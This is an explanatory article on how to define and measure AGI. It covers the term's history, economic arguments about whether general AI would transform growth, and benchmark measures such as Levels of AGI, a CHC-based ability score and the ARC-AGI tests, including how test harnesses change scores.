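# How to Measure How Transformative AI Is: Generality and Its Alternatives

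## What did "general" mean when AGI was contrasted with narrow AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually at or above the level of a human. Definitions conflict on how wide the range must be and how high the level. Researchers adopted the term in the 2000s to distinguish their goal from "narrow AI", meaning systems that do one task or a small family of tasks, and many people assumed that a general system would transform society. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT now handle a very wide variety of tasks and count as general by several definitions, but their measured effect on productivity and employment is still small. Either the effect is delayed, or generality was never a good way to predict it and other measures would be better, such as the paid work a system can do or how long it can pursue a goal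 unaided. Which explanation is right depends largely on what people meant by "general".

IBM's Deep Blue, the most famous narrow system, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess in a match decided on 11 May 1997, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*. It examined some 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned for chess. None of this was useful for anything else, and people would have had to rewrite much of Deep Blue before it could play draughts.

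Other narrow systems did learn from data. A spam filter learns which words are more common in messages that users have marked as junk than in ordinary mail, and scores new messages accordingly. A bank's fraud detector flags card payments that differ too much from the customer's usual places, amounts and hours. Both improve with experience, but only at the task they were built for, so training a spam filter on more spam won't enable it to detect stolen cards.

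Narrow AI could be both capable and important. Treder (2005), in *Advanced Human Intelligence*, quotes a magazine essay in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". Kurzweil's examples were programs that route phone calls, diagnose heart disease and land aeroplanes. Narrow AI had already spread through the economy two decades ago, without anyone needing to build a general system first.

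A general system was supposed to differ from a narrow one in how it acquired its abilities as well as in how many it had. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on the subject, Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that could solve problems in any domain, in the sense that a person can. It should operate autonomously, learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and improve at unfamiliar kinds of problems as it encountered more of them. An employee who moves from the warehouse to the accounts department is bad at the new job at first, but learns it with a colleague's help. A general system should likewise be able to learn a new kind of task without an engineer rebuilding it.

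### The original goal and the retreat from it

The goal of general AI is much older than the term "AGI". In August 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". They based the proposal on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In a 2018 essay on the field's origins, the roboticist Rodney Brooks lists the topics as getting computers to use human language, form concepts, improve themselves and think creatively. Brooks notes that the world then had only a handful of digital computers, each with at most a few tens of kilobytes of memory.

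One early program, the General Problem Solver, had "general" in its name. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could solve them. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Pennachin and Goertzel say these are not really general problems, because the program did no learning. It applied one rigid procedure to any puzzle that fit.

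Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, writes in his online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), that mainstream AI moved from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because researchers had recognised how hard the original problem was. According to Brooks, researchers found sub-problems they could make progress on, such as planning, computer vision, game playing and natural language processing, and each group set up its own journals and conferences. But he says they all still ultimately wanted human-level intelligence, however narrow their results looked.

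The disagreement is about whether solving specialised problems one by one leads to general intelligence. If it does, a field that solves vision, then planning, then language is on its way to a general machine and needs no separate movement to build one. Pennachin and Goertzel thought this only partly true because, in their view, the best way to build one mental function in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated mind. Later developments fit neither side's view well. The systems that turned out to be broad grew out of natural language processing and neural networks, two of the specialised fields on Brooks's list, which weakens the idea that specialists were taking the wrong approach. But nobody assembled those systems from finished parts, since a single method, applied on a vast scale, produced many abilities at once.

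### How the goal got its name

People who wanted the old goal back needed a word for it, but the obvious choice, "strong AI", already had another meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle had used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, a thesis he rejected. He used "weak AI" for the view that computers are merely useful tools for studying minds. Because Searle was asking whether there is any understanding behind the behaviour, a machine could do every job in the economy and still not be strong AI in his sense.

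Kurzweil still used "strong AI", but for something closer to broad human-level ability, and he used "narrow AI" for its opposite. In a 1991 interview that TechRadar has revisited, he had already described the systems of the day as emulating human intelligence "within a narrow domain".

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories, or an arms industry run entirely by AI, would push rival states into a runaway arms race. By AGI he meant machines, not necessarily conscious, that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that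 would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane, analysing intelligence and planning a battle.

That definition contains two tests: how the machine compares with a brain, and where an employer or a military commander could put it to work. Gubrud required both, so he never had to consider a machine that passes the first and fails the second. Such a machine might reason better than most people but be unable to run the mine, because it loses track of the job after an hour or because the owners will not hand over control. He did make a good guess that real systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would bypass human equivalence instead of stopping at it.

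Gubrud's phrase attracted little notice, and the people who made it popular arrived at it independently. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked it better than the other suggestions. He rejected "Strong AI" because Searle had already used the term, and because it implied that existing systems were weak, when Deep Blue, for example, was strong at chess. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use of "AGI" only some years later.

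The book came out in 2006, though many citations give 2007 and Goertzel remembers 2005. Springer's catalogue dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006 and the electronic edition to 17 January 2007, with a 2007 copyright line.

Gubrud's 1997 definition compares AGI with human workers and soldiers, while the contrast with specialised software comes from Goertzel's circle. Some later accounts simplify this history. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, presents the 1997 term as a counterpoint to expert systems, which were programs that applied hand-written rules in one specialism. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says Goertzel's circle chose the term in reaction to projects like Deep Blue, because they felt that colleagues had lost sight of the main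 goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered it "a pejorative" that arbitrarily divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, even though many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

### Breadth, skill and learning

Everyone in this story took human beings as the model. Psychologists have long observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many of them put this down to a common factor, which they call *g*. Goertzel counted the echo of *g* among the advantages of the new name. The observation is about people, though, and it makes it easy to treat as one thing what are really three:

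- **breadth**, the number and variety of tasks a system can handle;
- **skill**, how well it does each of them;
- **learning**, whether it can take on tasks for which nobody prepared it.

An adult with a wide range of abilities acquired them by learning and is usually at least passable at each, so the single word "general" could cover range, learning and competence without much harm. A machine can have one of these without the others.

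Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which has superhuman skill but almost no breadth, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. If asked, an early model would attempt a poem, a translation, a recipe or a line of computer code, but it would do none of them well.

The model could attempt these tasks even though its training had only one objective, which was to predict the next word. A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. During training, a computer shows the network passages of text with the continuation hidden, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. This repeats over a large share of everything people have written. Although prediction is a single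 task, as chess is, it draws on nearly every other task because the text people write contains them. The next word after "The French for 'cheese' is" depends on a translation, the word after a long column of figures and "Total:" depends on a sum, and the murderer's name on the last page of a detective story depends on the plot. To keep getting better at prediction, a network has to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. A user can then set it a task by writing a text that the answer would naturally continue. Further training on examples of helpful answers makes the model follow instructions.

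Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, argues that language is an "AGI-complete" task because a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. The argument applies only to machines, since people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still play chess or compose music.

Language models fit the old idea of AGI least well in how they learn. A model can imitate a pattern from a few examples in its instructions, which is more than Deep Blue could do. But ordinary use does not alter the network, and what the model picks up in one conversation is gone in the next unless other software stores it and feeds it back. How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 collection on the theory of AGI, required both a capability not restricted to a narrow set of problems and an ability to generalise to fundamentally new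 areas. In an earlier formulation, which Wang quotes, they wrote that an AGI need not solve every kind of problem so long as it has "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". Taken literally, that excludes a machine that does ten thousand jobs but cannot learn another, even though it includes one that knows nothing yet but can learn anything.

Most people now take AGI to mean instead a system that can solve the problems humans can solve. By this definition, breadth and skill count regardless of how the system acquired them, and Wang traces many of the current disputes over language models to this definition. Two people can agree on everything a model does, yet one will say that AGI has arrived while the other objects, as the AGI pioneer Joscha Bach does in Musser's article, that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the entire internet first.

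People's generality also has limits. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. One can accept her examples and still call intelligence "general", provided the word means a matter of degree. Goertzel conceded that no real intelligence is totally general.

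The early definitions also included self-control, which a language model lacks on its own. Pennachin and Goertzel wanted a program that controls itself, and a definition of Goertzel's that appears in the essay *agi (disambiguation)* includes "autonomous self-control". A language model by itself returns text and stops. Developers can use it to build an agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Software around the model carries out the action that the model's text specifies, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again, repeating this until the job is finished or has plainly failed.

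Researchers compare models and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some popular benchmarks are human exams, such as the bar exam for American lawyers. An exam can be short because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who passes the bar can very probably also read a client's letter, notice what is missing from it and remember the case next week, so nobody bothers to test for that. A machine's score doesn't support the same inference, and Mitchell warns that a model with a lawyer's score may be unable to do what a person with that score could do.

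## Why was generality expected to transform society?

People expected general AI to transform society mainly because a machine that could do any person's job would mean production was no longer limited by the number of people available to run machines. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote for the Bank of England, Anton Korinek (2026) compares this with an earlier change in what was scarce. Before industry, land was scarce because populations could grow but the land that fed them could not. Industry made capital (machines, buildings and equipment) easy to multiply, which left labour as the bottleneck until AGI lets people manufacture that too.

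The argument has five steps:

1. A general system can do any cognitive job that a person can do, at a competitive cost.
2. Its owners can copy it, so a second worker costs only the computing power to run it.
3. The copies add to the number of workers, whereas earlier tools only helped the existing workers do more.
4. Some of the copies do research, which speeds up invention, including the invention of better AI.
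5. Output grows faster, and part of it pays for more machines and more copies, so growth accelerates.

The numbers in the second step could be very large. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, Philip Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers today. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The 10 million figure is rough because nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

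### Adding tools and adding workers

A standard formula shows why extra workers would matter so much more than extra tools:

output = capital^0.4 × labour^0.6

The exponents reflect how an economy divides its income. About 60% goes to workers as wages and the rest to the owners of capital, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a June 2026 interview with Trammell and another economist, Alex Imas.

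If 100 units of capital and 100 workers produce an output of 100, doubling the capital raises output only to 132, because 2^0.4 is about 1.32. The same hundred people can't make full use of twice the equipment. Ten doublings of capital, a thousandfold increase, would multiply output by only 16.

If the economy doubles its capital and also adds 100 AI workers, its labour doubles too, so output doubles to 200. Ten such doublings would multiply output by 1,024. Because AI workers are machines, the economy can use what it produces to increase both capital and labour.

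This assumes that AI replaces labour completely. The formula can add AI workers to human ones only if an AI worker is as good as a person at every job. If some necessary tasks still required people, the supply of people would eventually limit output again.

### Which steps need generality

An AI system doesn't need to be general to be copied, since even a narrow one like a spam filter can be. The research step doesn't need generality either, only skill in a few fields. In his 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd thinks AI may automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. He also allows that a system could transform society by being superb at science, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

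Only the first and third steps need generality. When a machine takes over one task, the people who did it move to other tasks, and the machine remains a tool. A machine adds to the workforce only if it can also take over the tasks they move to. This is why Todd sets the threshold at AI that can do almost everything a person can do. Such AI is more like an expansion of the labour pool, whereas AI with a narrower range makes people more productive, as electricity and computers did while growth stayed near 2% a year.

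Trammell and Korinek show why it is uncertain whether a brilliant but narrow AI scientist would be enough to transform society. Ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and one estimate they use implies that the number of researchers must grow by 3% for technology to improve by 1%. Suppose that machines do all the research but production still needs people. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by about 1%, which pays for about 1% more machine researchers. They improve technology by another third of a percent, which leads to another ninth, and so on. These improvements add up to 1.5%, so long-run growth is 50% faster than before but doesn't explode.

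The answer changes if additional research produces larger improvements. In computer chips and software, a 1% increase in researchers has historically gone with an improvement of more than 1%. Each round of the loop would then be bigger than the last. Trammell and Korinek therefore think the effect of automating research alone could be either moderate or explosive. Automating all production, by contrast, speeds up growth greatly under almost any standard assumptions. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reports a compatible result about invention from Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University. He finds that covering many tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few, because physical experiments and regulatory approval hold up even an unlimited supply of intelligence.

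### How fast a fully automated economy could grow

Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, works out the consequences of the strictest definition of AGI in *Taking AGI Literally*, an unfinished draft from April 2026. He defines AGI as a machine that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. He imagines 100 million AI workers, about one for each top-end AI chip likely to exist in 2030, with the number doubling every year. In a standard model, output soon doubles nearly every year too. His figure for the first stage is too low. He says that doubling the workforce each year raises output by a third, but he gives labour an exponent of two-thirds, which makes the rise 59% even before anyone adds capital.

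In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), Damon Binder tries to replace the formula with data on real factories. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He first extends the case from cognitive to physical work by arguing that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, so a competent operator can do skilled physical work at a distance. The robots would also be cheap. One that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

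Binder then uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, which the industries also make. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a self-contained economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Applied to the American tables, his method gives a doubling of output roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

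The estimate is conservative in that it assumes no new technology. But it is a maximum for an economy made up largely of mines, machine shops and building sites, which is very different from today's economy. Binder thinks overall production would take several years to double the first time. He measures physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because prices would change drastically.

He has shown that steel, concrete and building time would not prevent very fast growth if machines did all the work, but not that machines ever will. His technical series, *The AI industrial explosion*, makes the same distinction when it argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That prediction "may be right", but it is about technology.

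### The case against any threshold

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that AGI "is not a milestone". The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, in their view, because a nuclear explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They argue that reaching AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately transformative. No level of capability has immediate economic effects, they say, because a technology changes the economy only as people build products on it, train staff, reorganise firms and change laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was extraordinary because it lasted so long.

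Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether AI can do a job depends on society as well as on the machine. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They say society shouldn't and won't, so no AI could do that job, however capable it was. On their view, a laboratory test can't settle whether AI can do such a job, and people could recognise AGI only in retrospect. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so AI can't escape them by improving its own design. They also don't expect automation to use up the available work, since people move to tasks that machines can't yet do.

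Their opponents' best reply is to that last claim. People can move to other tasks only while there are tasks that machines can't do. Trammell and Korinek point out that humans have a finite set of abilities, and a machine that matched them all could do any new job as soon as it appeared. Steven Byrnes, in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, says that AGI would resemble labour more than capital. Someone has to find a use for a lathe, whereas AGI as Byrnes defines it could found the company, learn the trade and run the lathe. The closest precedent he sees is the growth of the human population from a few thousand to eight billion.

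Past technologies were never complete substitutes in this sense. Trammell observed in the interview with Patel that nothing has yet been fully automated if one counts the work along the whole supply chain. Even for American computers and electronics, only about half the value goes to capital. The slow spread of electricity is therefore weaker evidence about how quickly AGI would spread than it looks. But there is also no example of a complete substitute spreading quickly.

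Cunningham argues that even slow adoption would not hold back growth much. Suppose the economy takes 20 years to close half the gap between what it produces and what it could produce. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times the starting level after five years. Closing 3.5% of that gap in a year would take actual output well past double its starting level. The argument's weak point is its assumption that adoption speeds up in proportion to the gap. A hospital with thirty times as much to gain from retraining its nurses would not retrain them thirty times faster. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such changes happen only as fast as people can adapt.

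Binder answers that AI workers would spread more like skilled immigrants than like cars, because a firm could simply give them tasks. He also doubts that a ban would hold everywhere, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be so much richer that "someone would say yes". This is plausible for factories but less convincing for medical trials, courts and schools, where the law often decides who may do the work.

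### How much of the dispute is about definitions

Cunningham lists people who seem to expect AGI without upheaval: the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Imas, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, and the respondents to a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. He says he doesn't know how much of the difference is a matter of definition.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Tyler Cowen said that it was AGI. In that sense of the word, AGI has already arrived without upheaval, but o3 was nowhere near able to do every human job.

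Imas disagrees more substantially. He thinks people may go on paying for human involvement even where a machine could do the work. In an experiment he described to Patel, people offered much more for a one-off art print if told that a person had made it. When told there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. If such preferences are common, people could keep their jobs and much of their income after full automation. Cunningham replies that this affects who gets paid, and that the output of everything else would still double every year. Imas himself puts little trust in individual economists' forecasts, so it would be unfair to say he predicts little change.

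The best evidence that definitions matter is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. They still disagreed about whether a laboratory could build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the real world.

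Many economists seem to reject the fast-growth argument even when asked to assume something close to AGI. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey that Cunningham cites, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, among others, to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and did them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists still forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. At that rate output doubles in 20 years, compared with about one year in Binder's calculation. Part of the gap may arise because the scenario leaves some tasks to people. The organisers also told respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI. The survey also found that experts disagreed more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

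### From AGI to any general system

The claim that AGI would transform society is strong but defensible if AGI means a complete substitute for human labour and people use it for work. It doesn't follow that any general system would transform society, because a system can handle a very wide range of tasks without being able to take over a single job.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine such a system, a much better version of o3, which could search the web and run code while it reasoned. The improved version could find any web page, however obscure, and beat any human at chess by downloading a chess engine. It would plausibly meet several definitions of AGI. But it would still not learn from experience, and they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks.

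An employer who bought this system would still need a person to check the results and finish the job. If it made each of the hundred workers in the earlier example 20% more productive, they would do the work of 120, and with the same capital, output would rise from 100 to 112. This gain is useful but happens only once, because there are still only a hundred people to supervise the next machine. Teaching the system to attempt another thousand kinds of task would not change that if each one still needed a person to check and finish the work.

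## How is generality measured, and do current systems have it?

Current AI systems are general by some measures and not by others. They can attempt nearly any task that people do at a computer, and in September 2026 one learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person needs. But on their own they retain nothing from one job to the next, and by some measures a single gap like that rules out generality.

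Four measures of generality have shaped the debate. The first measures success across all possible environments, the second skill across a wide range of tasks, the third performance in categories taken from human intelligence tests, and the fourth how efficiently a system learns something new.

### Success in every possible environment

The most abstract measure comes from Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the definition into a formula:

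Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning the rules that decide what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
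- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest program for an environment is 10 bits long, the agent's reward there is multiplied by 1/1,024, and if it is 20 bits long, by about a millionth. The weights also keep the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

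Nobody can calculate the result, because no program can work out K for every environment. The infinite sum alone would not be a problem, since one could stop early and accept a small error. But if a program could work out K, a programmer could use it to write a short program, perhaps a few thousand bits long, that goes through the environments in order, stops at the first with a complexity above a million bits, and simulates it. A few thousand bits would then be enough to simulate an environment that by definition needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

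*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Legg and Hutter's admission that turning their definition into a usable test involved "various practical challenges". Other researchers have tried to work around these challenges by sampling. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, for example, designed a test that generates interactive environments automatically and measures how well an agent adapts to them.

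So universal intelligence gives no score for GPT-6 or any other language model. Even if it did, the score would be a poor guide to economic change. Simulating an accounts department, with its customers, colleagues and software, would take an enormously long program, so the department's weight in the sum is practically zero, and an agent could fail in every office in the world with almost no effect on its score.

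### Skill against breadth

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, a grid that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Its examples date from that year:

| Level | Skill required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
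| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

This distinguishes a calculator from an early chatbot well, since the calculator can be high in the narrow column while the chatbot is low in the general one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) says that the "Competent" level of the general column matches what most people had previously meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

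To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. DeepMind's researchers left the list of tasks open, and the rating of a very uneven system depends on which tasks are included. Suppose a model is better than everyone at 40% of the tasks and no better than an unskilled person at the other 60%. It is rated "Emerging", the same level as a chatbot that does every task badly. If someone drops half of the tasks it is bad at, the same model is better than everyone at 57% of the remaining tasks and is rated "Competent" or better.

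### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. To test for this without an open-ended list of tasks, they take their categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from a century of test results by finding which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. It puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

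One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical or sensory, such as smell, touch and movement, and made ten categories from the rest. Each category is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
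| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, which includes recalling the gist of a story later and sticking to a user's correction without a reminder. Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread.

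The method has the same weakness as giving a language model the bar exam, since a test built for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI, distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from the abilities researchers infer from them. Repeating a list of digits may measure working memory well in people but not in a language model. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem but don't remove it. They test many narrow abilities separately, so that a workaround can't mask a model's weakness.

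"A Definition of AGI" says that its score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. GPT-5's score of 57%, for example, does not mean that it could do 57% of jobs.

#### What an average hides

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, accepts the ten categories but objects to averaging their scores, because an average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 55 on each of two abilities has the same average as one that scores 100 on one and 10 on the other, but the second system will do much worse at a job that needs both.

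Other kinds of average penalise uneven scores. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so for the uneven system it is 2 ÷ (1/100 + 1/10), or about 18. The geometric mean, the square root of 100 × 10, is about 32. For the even system, both means are still 55.

All of these belong to one family, the generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

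Here s₁ to sₙ are the ability scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives 33.5 for the uneven system.

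On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His 58% is one point above the total in the table.) He regards even 24% as generous, because the ten scores are averages that hide gaps. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes a zero for adapting to rules it has to work out from feedback.

The objection is right, but the 24% is much less robust than it looks. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make every mean with p at or below 0 zero, so Fourati replaces that score with 0.0001%. Replacing it with 1% instead would give about 36%. Fourati also imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but by his formula its adjusted score would more than double, to roughly 55%.

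The formula also gives strange results for people. A deaf adult who could do everything in the other nine categories would have an ordinary average of 90%, but Fourati's score would be just under 40%. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence, because people can often do a job without a particular ability, or with an aid that replaces it. Whether a weak ability limits the whole system depends on the job, so no single formula works for every job.

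Fourati supports the 24% figure by comparing it to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which one version of GPT-5 scored 18% and another 10%. This is weak evidence because there are many benchmarks, and some are bound to be hard enough to give a similar figure. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen above 95%.

### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed that test, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because with enough practice or hand-written rules a system can become superb at chess and still be useless at everything else. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from the old ones. By this definition, someone who reaches a given standard at a new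 card game after three hands is more intelligent than someone who needs three thousand.

His ARC-AGI tests are designed to make prior knowledge useless. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people. Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved without training.

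The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. These entries had to run offline on limited hardware. One model, trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model has, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the previous year's best entry. So a system can make substantial progress on a test of general intelligence without being general.

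ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal, and has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score at launch as 0.51%.

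The two kinds of test measure quite different things. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, at 92.5% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 7.78% on the games.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test.

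In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved a famous open problem in graph theory, was so bad at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The model reasons privately before each move, and ARC Prize's harness discarded that reasoning afterward. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh every time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

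OpenAI's harness kept the model's reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it became too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% comes from an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

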